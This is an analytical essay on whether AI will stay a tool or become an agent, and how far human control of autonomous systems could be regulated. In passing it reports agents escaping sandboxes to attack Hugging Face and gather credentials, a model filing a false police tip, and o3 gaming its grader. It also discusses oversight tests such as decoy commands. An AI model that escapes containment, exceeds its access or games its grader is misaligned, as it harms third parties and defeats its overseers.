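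The unit distance proof shows that a system can solve a prominent open problem without a large agent loop. The Navier–Stokes proof shows what a large loop can do, but it doesn't show that the loop was necessary, because the model was also much stronger than the company's public ones. A fair comparison would give the same model the same amount of computing power with and without a large loop. The nearest thing to that comparison is a stronger Navier–Stokes result, which Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, working with Claude, announced in November. Two experts with an AI could therefore compete with 10,000 agents, though the experts had worked on such problems for much longer than 88 hours.

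Mathematics is also unusually favourable to tools because a mathematician rarely needs new observations. In October, OpenAI published a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had expected such a proof to need new concepts, but that it came from unnoticed connections between familiar ones. A cure for a disease, by contrast, may depend on facts that nobody has measured, in which case reasoning about existing papers would not be enough and somebody or something would have to run experiments.

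### Prediction as the source of intelligence

The computer scientist Boaz Barak disagrees with Gwern about where an AI's intelligence comes from. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), he compares a language model to a forklift, which supplies strength for whatever job its user has. He accepts that people will build agents and that they will be useful. But he claims that most of an agent's intelligence comes from a large predictor inside it, trained on a fixed collection of text.

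Barak assumes that intelligence grows with the computing power used in training. He estimates that text prediction used 99.9% of the computation for models like GPT-3.5, and he describes the training that turned them into chatbots as a light "adapter". Prediction can use so much computation because the correct next word is already in the text, so each prediction can be checked immediately. Barak argues that nobody could run 3.6 trillion training steps if the model had to act and wait for a reward at each one.

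At one second per action, 3.6 trillion steps would take about 114,000 years. A million copies acting in parallel could finish in six weeks, which is feasible in a simulated game or a proof checker but would be much harder in a chemistry laboratory. Barak's point is therefore strongest for slow or expensive actions in the physical world, which are also the actions where mistakes do the most harm.

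But a training stage's share of computation is a poor measure of how much ability it adds. In METR's 2024 comparison, OpenAI's later training of GPT-4 raised its score on agent tasks about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did. The 99.9% figure also dates from before developers began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning.

A fixed collection of human text is also very different from a random sample. Scientists chose which experiments to run for most papers, and textbook writers kept the results that turned out to matter. Gwern makes a similar point about Go, where a program learns far more from human games than from boards with stones placed at random. A predictor trained on human writing therefore benefits from centuries of other people's active learning. This helps explain how Barak's predictor can become so capable without acting, and it suggests that progress would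 be harder beyond the areas people have explored.

Even if Barak is right about the source of intelligence, agents built on a predictor can be dangerous, and he does not claim that his view solves the safety problem. But his view makes the tool proposal more plausible, because developers could keep the predictor, which is the expensive component, free of goals and add only as much agency as a task needs.

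### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) expected general ability to come from a large collection of systems, a model he calls "comprehensive AI services". He starts from current practice, in which researchers and engineers build systems that perform particular tasks, and AI can increasingly do parts of that development work. Eventually, AI services might cover every task people want done, including developing new services. On this model, agents are one kind of product among many, and progress doesn't depend on them.

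A hospital that wants a drug for a rare infection might use a search service to collect the relevant papers, a chemistry service to propose molecules, a third service to predict which are toxic, and a fourth to design a trial. If no existing service can predict toxicity for this type of molecule, a development service trains one. Each service gets a limited task and stops when it finishes. The hospital's staff decide what to do with the results, and no single system spends months pursuing a cure.

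Drexler separates what a system knows from what it is trying to do. A translation service works better if it knows a lot about politics, because it can recognise what a politician's speech refers to, but that knowledge gives it no reason to change an election. He also separates good advice from persuasive advice. A service can rank plans by what would happen if the client followed them, without considering how to persuade the client. Grace's two paperclip programs illustrate the same distinction.

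Drexler's model includes reinforcement learning. He argues that training can produce curious, exploring systems whose skills are then useful for limited tasks, and that a system trained with rewards doesn't necessarily seek them afterwards. The results for o3 make the second claim look too optimistic as a general rule, although the failure to find the same effect in Olmo 3 gives it some support.

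In a passage that Gwern quotes, Bostrom had already objected to relying on many special-purpose programs. A modern economy contains an enormous range of tasks, and many of them would change before programmers could write software for them all. Software that could learn new tasks by itself would be much more useful, and it would require general intelligence.

Drexler's development service can handle changing tasks by producing new services for them. But a service that can work out what any new task requires, plan the training and test the result sounds a lot like the general intelligence Bostrom described. Drexler replies that improving a system for a limited task is itself a limited task. On this view, the development service can be very capable without having a lasting goal of its own. Whether it stays that way depends on how people train it and what they connect it to.

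In *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety*, Baumann (2020) sees some merit in the ideas and likes that Drexler questions common assumptions. But he thinks people should be much more uncertain about AI than Drexler's writing often suggests. Language models have since given a reason for that caution. One general model now translates, writes code and proposes molecules, while a reader of Drexler might have expected separate systems. Drexler later acknowledged that the technology had developed very differently from what he had anticipated, but maintained that his abstract model fitted well. A company can still use one general model to provide many limited services by giving each copy a different task and permissions.

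The Hugging Face break-in is more troubling for the model. Each agent there had the limited task of retrieving one hidden string, and hundreds of them attacked another company's systems anyway. Giving a service a limited task doesn't guarantee that it will use limited means, so its access needs to be limited too. In his report, Drexler himself warns that services could help people build dangerous agents or help those who want to do harm, and he says that the conditions for preventing agent-like behaviour from emerging need further study.

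### Leaving the choices to audited code

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* addresses the capability objection in an appendix. Bengio and his co-authors grant that a competitive system might have to search for information, run simulations and ask follow-up questions. They propose that ordinary code or people do these tasks, while the predictor only estimates probabilities. An auditor can then read the code's goals directly.

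The code could choose between experiments by using the predictor's forecasts of their results. Say there is a 50% chance that a drug works. Test A would come out positive 90% of the time if the drug works and 10% of the time if it doesn't. The figures for test B are 60% and 40%. The uncertainty starts at one bit. By a standard formula from information theory, test A removes about 0.53 bits on average and test B about 0.03, so the code recommends test A. The predictor provides all the knowledge, and the preference for informative tests is a line of code that anyone can read.

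*Safety from Honesty* requires such tool use to improve the answer to the current question, and allows the results to enter the predictor only as information to take into account. New documents must first go through contextualisation. If the developers train a component to choose searches or simulations, they should reward it for bringing the predictor's answers closer to the ideal posterior and must not reward it for what happens in the world afterwards.

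The last condition guards against the problem in the bank example, where a system could improve its forecasts by making the world easier to predict. Similarly, a component rewarded for accurate traffic forecasts could favour closing half a city's roads, even though its goal sounds purely scientific.

The arrangement would be enough for the preservative tests and for many laboratory experiments. It is less clear that it would be enough for skills that come from practice. The safety argument does not cover training the predictor on feedback from its own interactions, because that would bring back the pressure towards goals. A separate program could learn Go through self-play, and the predictor could learn from records of its games. But the developers would then have trained an agent, which they would need to control separately.

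The paper rules out reinforcement learning that would give the predictor a preference about the future state of the world, but this may leave room for other kinds. For example, a reward that depends only on whether Lean accepts a proof doesn't obviously create such a preference. However, o3 became more sensitive to its grader even with checkable answers.

The appendix answers the claim that a system without an agent at its core can't gather information. It doesn't show that such a system would perform as well as an agent trained from start to finish on the same task, and nobody has yet built such a system to compare the two. The paper also leaves the design of a version with full tool use to later work.

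### Which choices are dangerous

Gwern uses the word "action" for everything from attention mechanisms to experiments on real people, which can hide large differences in risk. The table sorts these uses of agency by how far their effects reach.

| Use of agency | Examples | What it improves | Direct danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices inside a computation | Which words to weigh, how long to reason, which proof step to try | Accuracy for the same computing power | Low, if people set the computing budget |
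| Choices of data | Which examples to study, which stored documents to read, which test to recommend | Learning from fewer examples | Low for stored data, higher if collecting it affects people |
| Actions in the world | Operating equipment, sending messages, using live websites | New evidence and finished work | High without approval or containment |

Much of the gain in intelligence that Gwern describes comes from the first two rows. The mathematical results of 2026 also came mostly from those rows. OpenAI's agents made millions of choices about fluid equations, but the internet they read was a stored copy. If Claude Haiku 4.5 had found the Philadelphia police form in such a copy, it could have filled in the form without sending anything to the police.

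The rows can be hard to separate. Running code is a choice inside a computation as long as the sandbox is sealed. The July agents also worked in sandboxes, but a shared service for installing software gave them a way out. Choices inside a computation can also be indirectly dangerous if training has produced an inner optimiser, because its answers might mislead the people who act on them.

Gwern goes further and denies that there is a firm boundary between a program and its surroundings. His example is Google Maps, the standard case of a tool. Drivers follow its routes, which changes the traffic and sometimes makes an area more congested. Gwern assumes that Google constantly tests different versions of Maps on its users and keeps the ones that get used more. If so, Google is selecting the software for its effects on people, and he concludes that the software has become an agent with a hidden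 goal, whatever its designers intended.

That conclusion depends more on how the map is selected than on its effect on traffic. Any useful advice, including a doctor's, changes the world. If a map were chosen only for how accurately it predicted travel times on past journeys, it would still affect traffic, but nothing in its development would favour one effect over another. If it were chosen because people spent more time using it, it could develop behaviour that serves the company at the driver's expense. Consequence-invariant training is supposed to remove this selection pressure.

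In a fictional case from Bostrom's book, as Williams recalls it, somebody asks an AI agent to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it converts the solar system into computing hardware to work on the problem. The real proof needed nothing like that. In the Navier–Stokes project, which used far more computing power than an ordinary question, OpenAI's staff decided how much to give the agents. The fictional agent's skill at mathematics makes the proof possible, but the agent is dangerous because it pursues the proof regardless of the consequences and can take resources for itself. The real cases are only partly reassuring, because some of the July agents started to collect credentials and access for much less important tasks.

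How much capability people lose by requiring a person to approve each of an AI's actions depends on the pace of the work. In an experiment where mould takes a day to grow, a technician who spends a minute approving each dose hardly delays the result. A robot that needs millions of attempts to learn to grip can't wait for approval each time, but its developers can let it practise in a simulation or a closed room, where dropping things does no harm. Tasks that need constant practice on real people or live systems are the difficult cases, because the same actions produce the most useful experience and the most serious mistakes.

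## Will competition push developers from tools to agents?

The simpler half of Gwern's case against tool AI is that people would mostly choose agents even if tools were just as intelligent, because they want the job done for them. Waiting for a person's approval does little harm in a slow experiment, but in a faster business it could lose a customer to a competitor. A stock trader, for example, can't use even excellent advice about a price that will last a few microseconds.

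### How a reviewer limits the speed

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall gain when only part of a process gets faster. If human review takes a fraction *h* of the total time and everything else becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

times as fast. However large *s* is, this can't exceed 1/*h*. If review takes half the time, removing all the other delay at most doubles the speed. If review takes 90% of the time, the gain is at most about 11%, because 1/0.9 is 1.11.

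As the software improves, human review accounts for a larger share of the delay. For example, a clerk at an insurance company might still spend ten minutes checking each claim that the software has assessed.

| Software's time per claim | Clerk's time | Total | Gain in speed from dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 2 times |
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 3 times |
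| 1 minute | 10 minutes | 11 minutes | 11 times |
| 6 seconds | 10 minutes | 10 minutes 6 seconds | 101 times |

The clerk works equally well in every row, but a competitor gains more and more by not using one. Gwern thinks this gain can eventually justify replacing a person with an AI that is worse in many other ways.

The table describes one claim from start to finish. A company with thousands of claims can hire more clerks, and each clerk can check one claim while the software assesses others. A clerk who checks six claims an hour can keep up with six copies of the software if each copy takes an hour per claim. If the software takes only a minute per claim, the company has to pay for more clerks to benefit from the extra speed. Review is then mainly a cost, which is easier to justify for large claims than for small ones.

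Anthropic similarly found that by August 2026, its employees' interactive agents worked six hours for every hour the employees worked (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*). Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) reports from the same study that the agent in an interactive session is idle 80% of the time, waiting for a person to answer.

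By Amdahl's law, an infinitely fast model would speed up such a session by at most 25%, while a person who always answered instantly would make it five times as fast. Not all of the waiting is review, since the person may be busy with another agent or at lunch. But Wilmers and colleagues also conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. Employees have responded by building tools that show them what their agents are doing and by monitoring groups of agents instead of approving each step.

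### Trading, drones and chess

In high-frequency trading, programs place orders within microseconds. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react, which is too slow to approve each order. Gwern links this to the collapse of Knight Capital, an American firm whose faulty software lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012. He argues that no firm could keep many people in the loop and stay profitable, so when something went wrong, it was hard for anyone to find the fault in time.

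Trading is an imperfect guide to general-purpose agents. A trading program has narrow abilities and can send only a few kinds of order. People can limit in advance how much it may buy or lose, and a computer can enforce those limits as fast as the program trades. Competition removed human approval of individual trades, but firms and regulators still decide what the programs may do.

Military drones are a less settled case. In Gwern's account, which runs to about 2019, the US Air Force struggled to recruit and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and there were signs that the pressure of operations was leading them to approve decisions without really reviewing them. The military had promised to keep a person in every decision to use force, but by 2019 Pentagon papers covered autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards. The papers are evidence of the direction of change,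 but they don't show how far it has gone. Armies do have a stronger motive than most companies to adopt autonomous systems, because they fear losing a war. Autonomy also lets a drone keep working when the enemy jams its radio link.

In advanced chess, each side is a team of a person and a computer. Gwern describes how grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players below grandmaster level won by leaving most of the play to the program and choosing well among its suggestions. From around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

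A useful human reviewer can become harmful as the program improves, even if the reviewer's skill stays the same. Suppose a program makes five bad moves in 100, and its human partner corrects three of them but spoils two good moves. The team makes one fewer bad move than the program alone. If a better program makes only one bad move in 100, the same partner will correct 0.6 of a move on average and still spoil about two, so the program would do better alone.

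Chess has fixed rules, however, and nobody disputes the goal. When a doctor and a patient discuss a treatment, the patient also decides which risks are worth taking. The patient is still needed for that decision even if a program becomes more accurate.

Competition can also make a product more goal-directed while leaving a person in charge of every action. YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting what a user would watch next, then switched to reinforcement learning. In a 2019 talk that Gwern quotes, the lead author of this work called the change the site's biggest improvement from a single launch in two years. The new system could take account of the later effects of its recommendations and lead users "toward a different state". Users still chose every video themselves, so requiring human approval would not have prevented the change. Consequence-invariant training would forbid such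 a system, but a company that adopted this training would give up the gain.

### The 2012 forecasts

In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky wrote that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work", because practically all existing software worked that way. Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that most lines of code don't work that way. A computer reallocates memory without asking its owner, a car changes its fuel mixture without suggesting it to the driver, and factory robots move without anyone's approval. He argued that people overestimate how much software makes suggestions because they notice the small part that communicates with them.

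Yudkowsky thought programmers ask for human input only when it is worth the trouble, and that it usually isn't. On this view, systems that combine a person and a machine would appear mainly where the machine couldn't yet do part of the task. His examples rebut the claim about existing software, but they are all narrow systems, so they are weak evidence of how a general one would work.

Gwern made the more definite forecast that people would systematically prefer agents unless tools were considerably better. He describes Drexler as expecting narrow tools to win economically despite the benefits of agency.

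When chatbots became popular in late 2022, Karnofsky's argument looked fairly good. The most general AI available answered questions and left its users to decide what to do with the answers. It had broad knowledge long before it could reliably complete a 50-step task, which was some evidence against the view that general ability requires agency.

The LessWrong discussion *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* revisited the debate 11 years after the original exchange. One commenter credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI but thought Gwern was winning, because people were turning the new models into agents as fast as they could. Another observed that a chatbot usually interprets requests with common sense. It would understand that "fill the cauldron" doesn't mean flooding the room, a mistake described in earlier warnings about AI. This probably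 made agents more attractive to businesses, since a system that understands ordinary instructions seems to need less supervision.

By the end of 2026, the leading developers were training their models to act as agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would have reached about six hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that it had reached up to 27 hours and was doubling about every 3.6 months. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

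Even forecasters who follow these measurements closely found them hard to predict. In January, when the best model's horizon was about five hours, Cotra (2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*) guessed that the horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, METR had measured another model at about 12 hours, and she already thought her forecast was much too conservative. The November figure suggests that her January forecast was quite close.

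These figures measure what agents can do, and their exact values are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

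Karnofsky was therefore right that a very general system could begin as a tool, but wrong about the default for the strongest systems. Yudkowsky and Gwern better predicted developers' move toward agents. How far ordinary businesses have made the same move is a separate question.

### How many companies use agents

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports the results of McKinsey's annual survey. "Scaling" here means using agents beyond a trial, and large organisations are those with more than $1 billion in annual revenue.

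| Share of respondents | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large organisations scaling AI agents | 27% | 40% |
| Smaller organisations scaling AI agents | 22% | 22% |
| All organisations attributing some operating profit to AI | About 37% | 37% |

All the growth was in large organisations. Coding agents were the most developed use, with 31% of large organisations scaling them. The figures don't show how much the agents are allowed to do without approval.

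If agents gave companies a decisive advantage, more companies might have reported higher profits by now. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 80% of respondents thought AI had made them more productive, yet the share seeing an effect on profit didn't change. But a real advantage can exist without raising profits. If every insurer halves the cost of handling a claim, competition may force them all to lower their prices, and an insurer that refused to use the software would still lose business.

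Companies may also need time to reorganise. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said that the most valuable uses often involved redesigning jobs and workplaces around AI. They described few layoffs but less hiring. A company that has redesigned its jobs this way will find it harder to bring back human approval, especially if it has stopped training beginners. At Anthropic itself, the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, according to Dominguez. Junior hires would normally go on to become experienced reviewers.

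Agents also perform worse in ordinary work than on benchmarks. The tasks used in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* have clear instructions and are scored automatically, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that a computer can't score.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares an extrapolation from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. The extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate in September 2026. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the real horizons at about 12 and nine minutes. Part of the gap arises because the extrapolation converts a general index of AI ability into task lengths instead of using direct measurements by METR. But an agent that is reliable only on ten-minute tasks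 will often need a person, so tools and supervised assistants can compete for longer than the benchmarks suggest.

An agent with a low average success rate can still complete some tasks reliably. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company that can tell which tasks the agent does reliably can stop checking those and keep a person to review the others.

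### Where people remain in charge

Much software has stayed passive because nobody wanted it to act. A spreadsheet or word processor does nothing until somebody types, and rivals that act on their own have not replaced them. People often use these programs to work out what they think, so having a program finish the document would defeat the purpose. The market for agents can grow a lot without ending demand for these tools.

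In other fields, the law requires a human operator. Airliners have had capable autopilots for decades, but regulators still require pilots. Gwern doubts that pilots improve safety, because human error now causes most accidents. That is incomplete evidence, because accident records include the crashes pilots caused but mostly omit the failures they recovered from. Either way, the rule applies to every airline, so none loses passengers to a competitor without pilots.

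Some companies have become more cautious by choice. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys in which the technology site VentureBeat asked companies whether they let agents change software already in use with automated tests as the only check. Among companies with autonomous agents, the share that allowed this or planned to within a year fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

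Of the companies that test their AI systems before release, 61% said that at least one had passed and then caused a failure that affected customers, which gave them reason to distrust the tests. Among people with the final say over buying AI, the fall was even larger, from 88% to 61%. But the August survey had only 140 respondents, and both groups were self-selected readers and panel members, so some of the change may reflect who answered. Plumb notes that the data don't show what caused it.

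That same August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers. The two developments are compatible, because a company can let an agent write and test code and still have a person decide whether to release it to customers. Under this arrangement, people give up many small approvals but keep the few where a mistake would be most serious, which is less restrictive than pure tool AI.

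### Whether policy can change the pressure

Yudkowsky's comparison of costs and benefits also shows what a government could change. Suppose one payment in 1,000 contains an error that would cost £50,000, and a reviewer catches half of these errors. Each review saves an average of 0.001 × 0.5 × £50,000 = £25, so it is worth doing if it costs £5 in staff time.

Suppose the company pays only a tenth of the loss and other people bear the rest. The review then saves the company only £2.50, so a profit-maximising company will drop it, even though society as a whole would be better off keeping it. Making the company legally liable for the full loss would give it a reason to keep the reviewer. The pressure to remove people therefore depends partly on who pays for mistakes. Liability doesn't help if the review is useless, as in chess, or if the loss is larger than the company could ever pay.

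AI developers also put pressure on each other, because they use agents to build their next models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR report on Anthropic. The report estimates that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that most of the speedup probably comes from AI doing research.

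If AI accounts for between half and all of a doubling in the rate of progress, a developer that gave up this help would progress at 1 to 1.5 times the old rate, losing between a quarter and half of its current speed. This is an upper estimate of the loss from using only tools, because researchers could still ask a tool for ideas and run the experiments themselves. But even a quarter is a lot for one developer to give up if the others don't.

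In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced AI, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for greater caution, as Plumb notes. Their companies kept competing, perhaps because each would slow down only if the others did, although a company might also support a slowdown in public without wanting one.

Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but adds that "the pressure will always be there". Chess shows that a rule can hold against such pressure for a long time. Programs have been stronger than the best players for many years, and tournaments between people still forbid their use. The ban works reasonably well because it applies to both players, organisers can search them for hidden devices, and spectators want to watch people play. An insurer's customers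 mostly don't care who assessed their claim, so a ban on agents in insurance would depend more on inspectors. With military drones, no organiser has authority over both sides, so a country that keeps people in charge must either trust its rival to do the same or find a way to check.

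## Could a limit on autonomy be written and enforced?

A law can't make an army or an insurer keep people in charge unless it defines which systems are too autonomous. Two proposals from early 2025 try to set that limit. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre objects to systems that combine autonomy with two other properties. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) object to autonomy itself once people have given up too much control.

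### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre takes AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that the worst risks come from systems strong in all three.

- *Autonomy* is strong if a system can carry out tasks of many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without significant human oversight. It also counts as strong if someone could easily make the system do so. Trading bots qualify, but GPT-4 doesn't.
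- *Generality* is strong if a system handles a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody trained it for. GPT-4 qualifies, but AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, doesn't.
- *Intelligence* is strong if a system matches human experts at what it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and o3 qualify, but GPT-4 doesn't.

His rules become stricter as the properties add up. A safety case is a developer's argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough.

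| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | A safety case for some uses |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
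| 4 | Above a cap on computation | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The cap is 10^27 operations for training or 10^20 operations per second in use, and it would stay in place until countries agreed to lift it. Aguirre expects it to weaken over time. He cites a finding that the computation image-recognition systems needed for the same performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same rate held for the most capable models, a developer could match a model at today's cap in five years with about a hundredth of the computation.

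Because a licensing agency would take years to set up, Aguirre wants to change liability law first. Like companies that transport explosives today, developers of tier 3 systems would pay for any harm they caused, even if they had been careful. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive, trained with little computation, or provably controllable. These rules would give companies a financial reason to build tools, although Aguirre accepts that lawsuits are the wrong way to prevent a very large disaster.

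He answers two common objections. The first is that regulation harms innovation, and he replies that good rules change the direction of innovation but not the amount. The second is that people would lose the benefits of AGI. He replies that they can still build it later if someone finds a safe way, but they may be unable to undo a mistake. He admits that waiting would delay some cures and considers this a real loss.

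More seriously, his definition of autonomy would treat tools and agents alike. It was reasonable to leave out GPT-4, which mostly got stuck when people put it in a loop. But anyone can easily make the leading models of 2026 autonomous, so they belong in tier 3 even if a company sells them only as chatbots.

Aguirre partly concedes this in a footnote, writing that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. He suggests training models to be poor at planning, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Either would remove much of what Karnofsky wanted from a tool. Bengio's Scientist AI might also fail to count as "passive", because the term covers what a system could do after modest changes, and its designers don't rule out using it inside an agent. LawZero might then have to qualify by proving that the system is controllable.

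### Who decides what the program does next

Mitchell and colleagues all worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked the following year. They grade systems by how much the model decides what a program does. The examples below are for a hypothetical shop's email assistant.

| Level | What the model decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | Displays a summary of an email |
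| Router | Which of two paths the program takes | Separates complaints from orders |
| Tool call | Which ready-made function to run, and with what inputs | Looks up an order number |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | Checks an order, then the stock, then issues a refund |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes and runs a program that changes 300 orders |

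They oppose only the last of the five levels, where the model can write its own functions. At the other four, the developers wrote every function the model can use, so they can prevent it from contacting outsiders, for example. A model that writes its own functions may get around such a block in a way nobody foresaw.

To support this, Mitchell and colleagues examined how greater autonomy would affect 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They found that it increases some benefits, including efficiency and help for disabled users, but also increases risks to safety, security and privacy. They saw "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. The analysis draws on product descriptions and earlier research and doesn't measure how often systems at each level of autonomy cause harm.

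"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" describes a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. This is a good reason to require human involvement in irreversible decisions, but a weaker reason to ban a program that writes its own code to tidy spreadsheets.

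Some researchers think fully autonomous machines would help people understand human intelligence or compensate for human error, and others think AGI would have to be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over AGI if anyone builds it. They ask developers to adopt the levels of autonomy, build reliable overrides and find ways to verify that agents stay within their limits, but propose no law or penalty.

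Since then, writing and running code has become common in commercial agents, so a ban on the top level would cover many popular products. Mitchell and colleagues' introduction describes full autonomy more narrowly than their table does, as running self-written code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent in a sealed sandbox might therefore be acceptable. But OpenAI's July agents also worked in sandboxes, and an inspector who trusted the design would have approved them.

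The levels also don't track harm very closely. Claude Haiku 4.5 could have sent its false police tip with ready-made functions for opening pages and filling in forms. It would then count as a multi-step agent, which is allowed.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels of autonomy by the user's role instead of the system's code: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They treat autonomy as a choice the developer makes, separate from how capable the system is, and suggest that agents could carry autonomy certificates. The user's role is closer than the code to what a law on human control needs to cover, but that role can change from one minute to the next.

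### Three hard cases

The definitions differ most on systems near the border between tool and agent. The table applies them to a coding assistant whose user has approved every action in advance, a chatbot paired with a separate program that executes its answers, and an agent that only reorders stock for a shop. Every general model in the table is as capable as the best models of 2026.

| System | *Keep the Future Human* | Mitchell and colleagues | Could an inspector tell? |
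|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant with advance approval | Tier 3, with or without the approval requests | Fully autonomous, unless its code stays within set limits | Yes, from the settings and logs |
| Chatbot plus a separate program | Tier 3 even without the program | Simple processor alone, but multi-step or fully autonomous with the program | Only by examining both parts |
| Stock-ordering agent | Tier 1 or 2 if trained only for this job, tier 3 if it uses a general model | Multi-step agent, so allowed | Yes, if its functions and permissions are fixed |

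The coding assistant example raises the question of whether approval in advance counts as approval. A company could argue that its user authorised everything the agent did. In an analysis of a US Senate bill on consumer agents, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The user authorised a booking, but arguably not that one. The firm points out that the bill doesn't specify who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation.

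Requiring separate approval for each action would not guarantee human control, because people can click without reading. Inspectors could check the logs for this, since someone who approved 500 commands in five minutes spent an average of only 0.6 seconds on each. A better test would be to slip harmless imitations of dangerous commands in among those awaiting approval. Suppose the law required reviewers to stop at least half of the imitations, and a reviewer stopped three out of 20. Someone who met the standard would stop so few only about once in 800 tests. Judging by Anthropic's test with disguised commands, Claude Code's users would almost certainly fail. This method measures human control directly, but companies would have to let inspectors into their working systems without warning the reviewers.

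The company that runs the chatbot sees only requests and answers. Hundreds of requests an hour, each containing the output of the last command, would suggest that a program is running the model in a loop. A slower loop could look like a programmer pasting error messages into a chat window. If the user has downloaded the model and runs it on their own computer, the company sees nothing. An inspector would have to examine that computer, and might not know to do so.

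The stock-ordering agent looks like the easiest case, but "narrow" can describe its training or its permissions. Aguirre's exemption requires a system that developers specifically designed and trained for limited tasks. A shop would probably find it cheaper to give a general model a short instruction, and such a system wouldn't qualify. Requiring narrow training makes sense after the Hugging Face attack, in which each agent had a single narrow task. Still, an agent that can send only one kind of order, to one supplier, for up to £500 is fairly safe however broad its model's training. An inspector can also check those permissions much more easily than the breadth of the training.

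### Official proposals in 2026

China has guidelines that divide decisions between people and agents in general terms. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that three government bodies issued them on 8 May. The guidelines, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, distinguish decisions reserved for the user, those that need the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make alone. Users must keep the right to know what an agent decides and to have the final say.

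The guidelines call for officials to define the boundaries but do not assign any particular decision to a category, so they leave open whether an agent needs permission to send an email or delete a file. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide where companies may use agents and can require registration, testing and recalls. Companies will mostly assess office and entertainment agents themselves.

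Geopolitechs adds that many Chinese experts consider fears of runaway agents overstated, because people can impose spending limits, restrict access and shut systems down. This objection is reasonable, since such controls might make a general limit on autonomy unnecessary. The Hugging Face attack two months later weakened the objection, because OpenAI had also restricted its agents' access.

According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, U.S. Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban models that repeatedly improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. It would cover only these kinds of autonomy, so a coding agent could still work alone all night on a customer's software. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace*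 (2026) similarly opposes fully automated self-improvement only where people lack the means to monitor and, if necessary, halt it.

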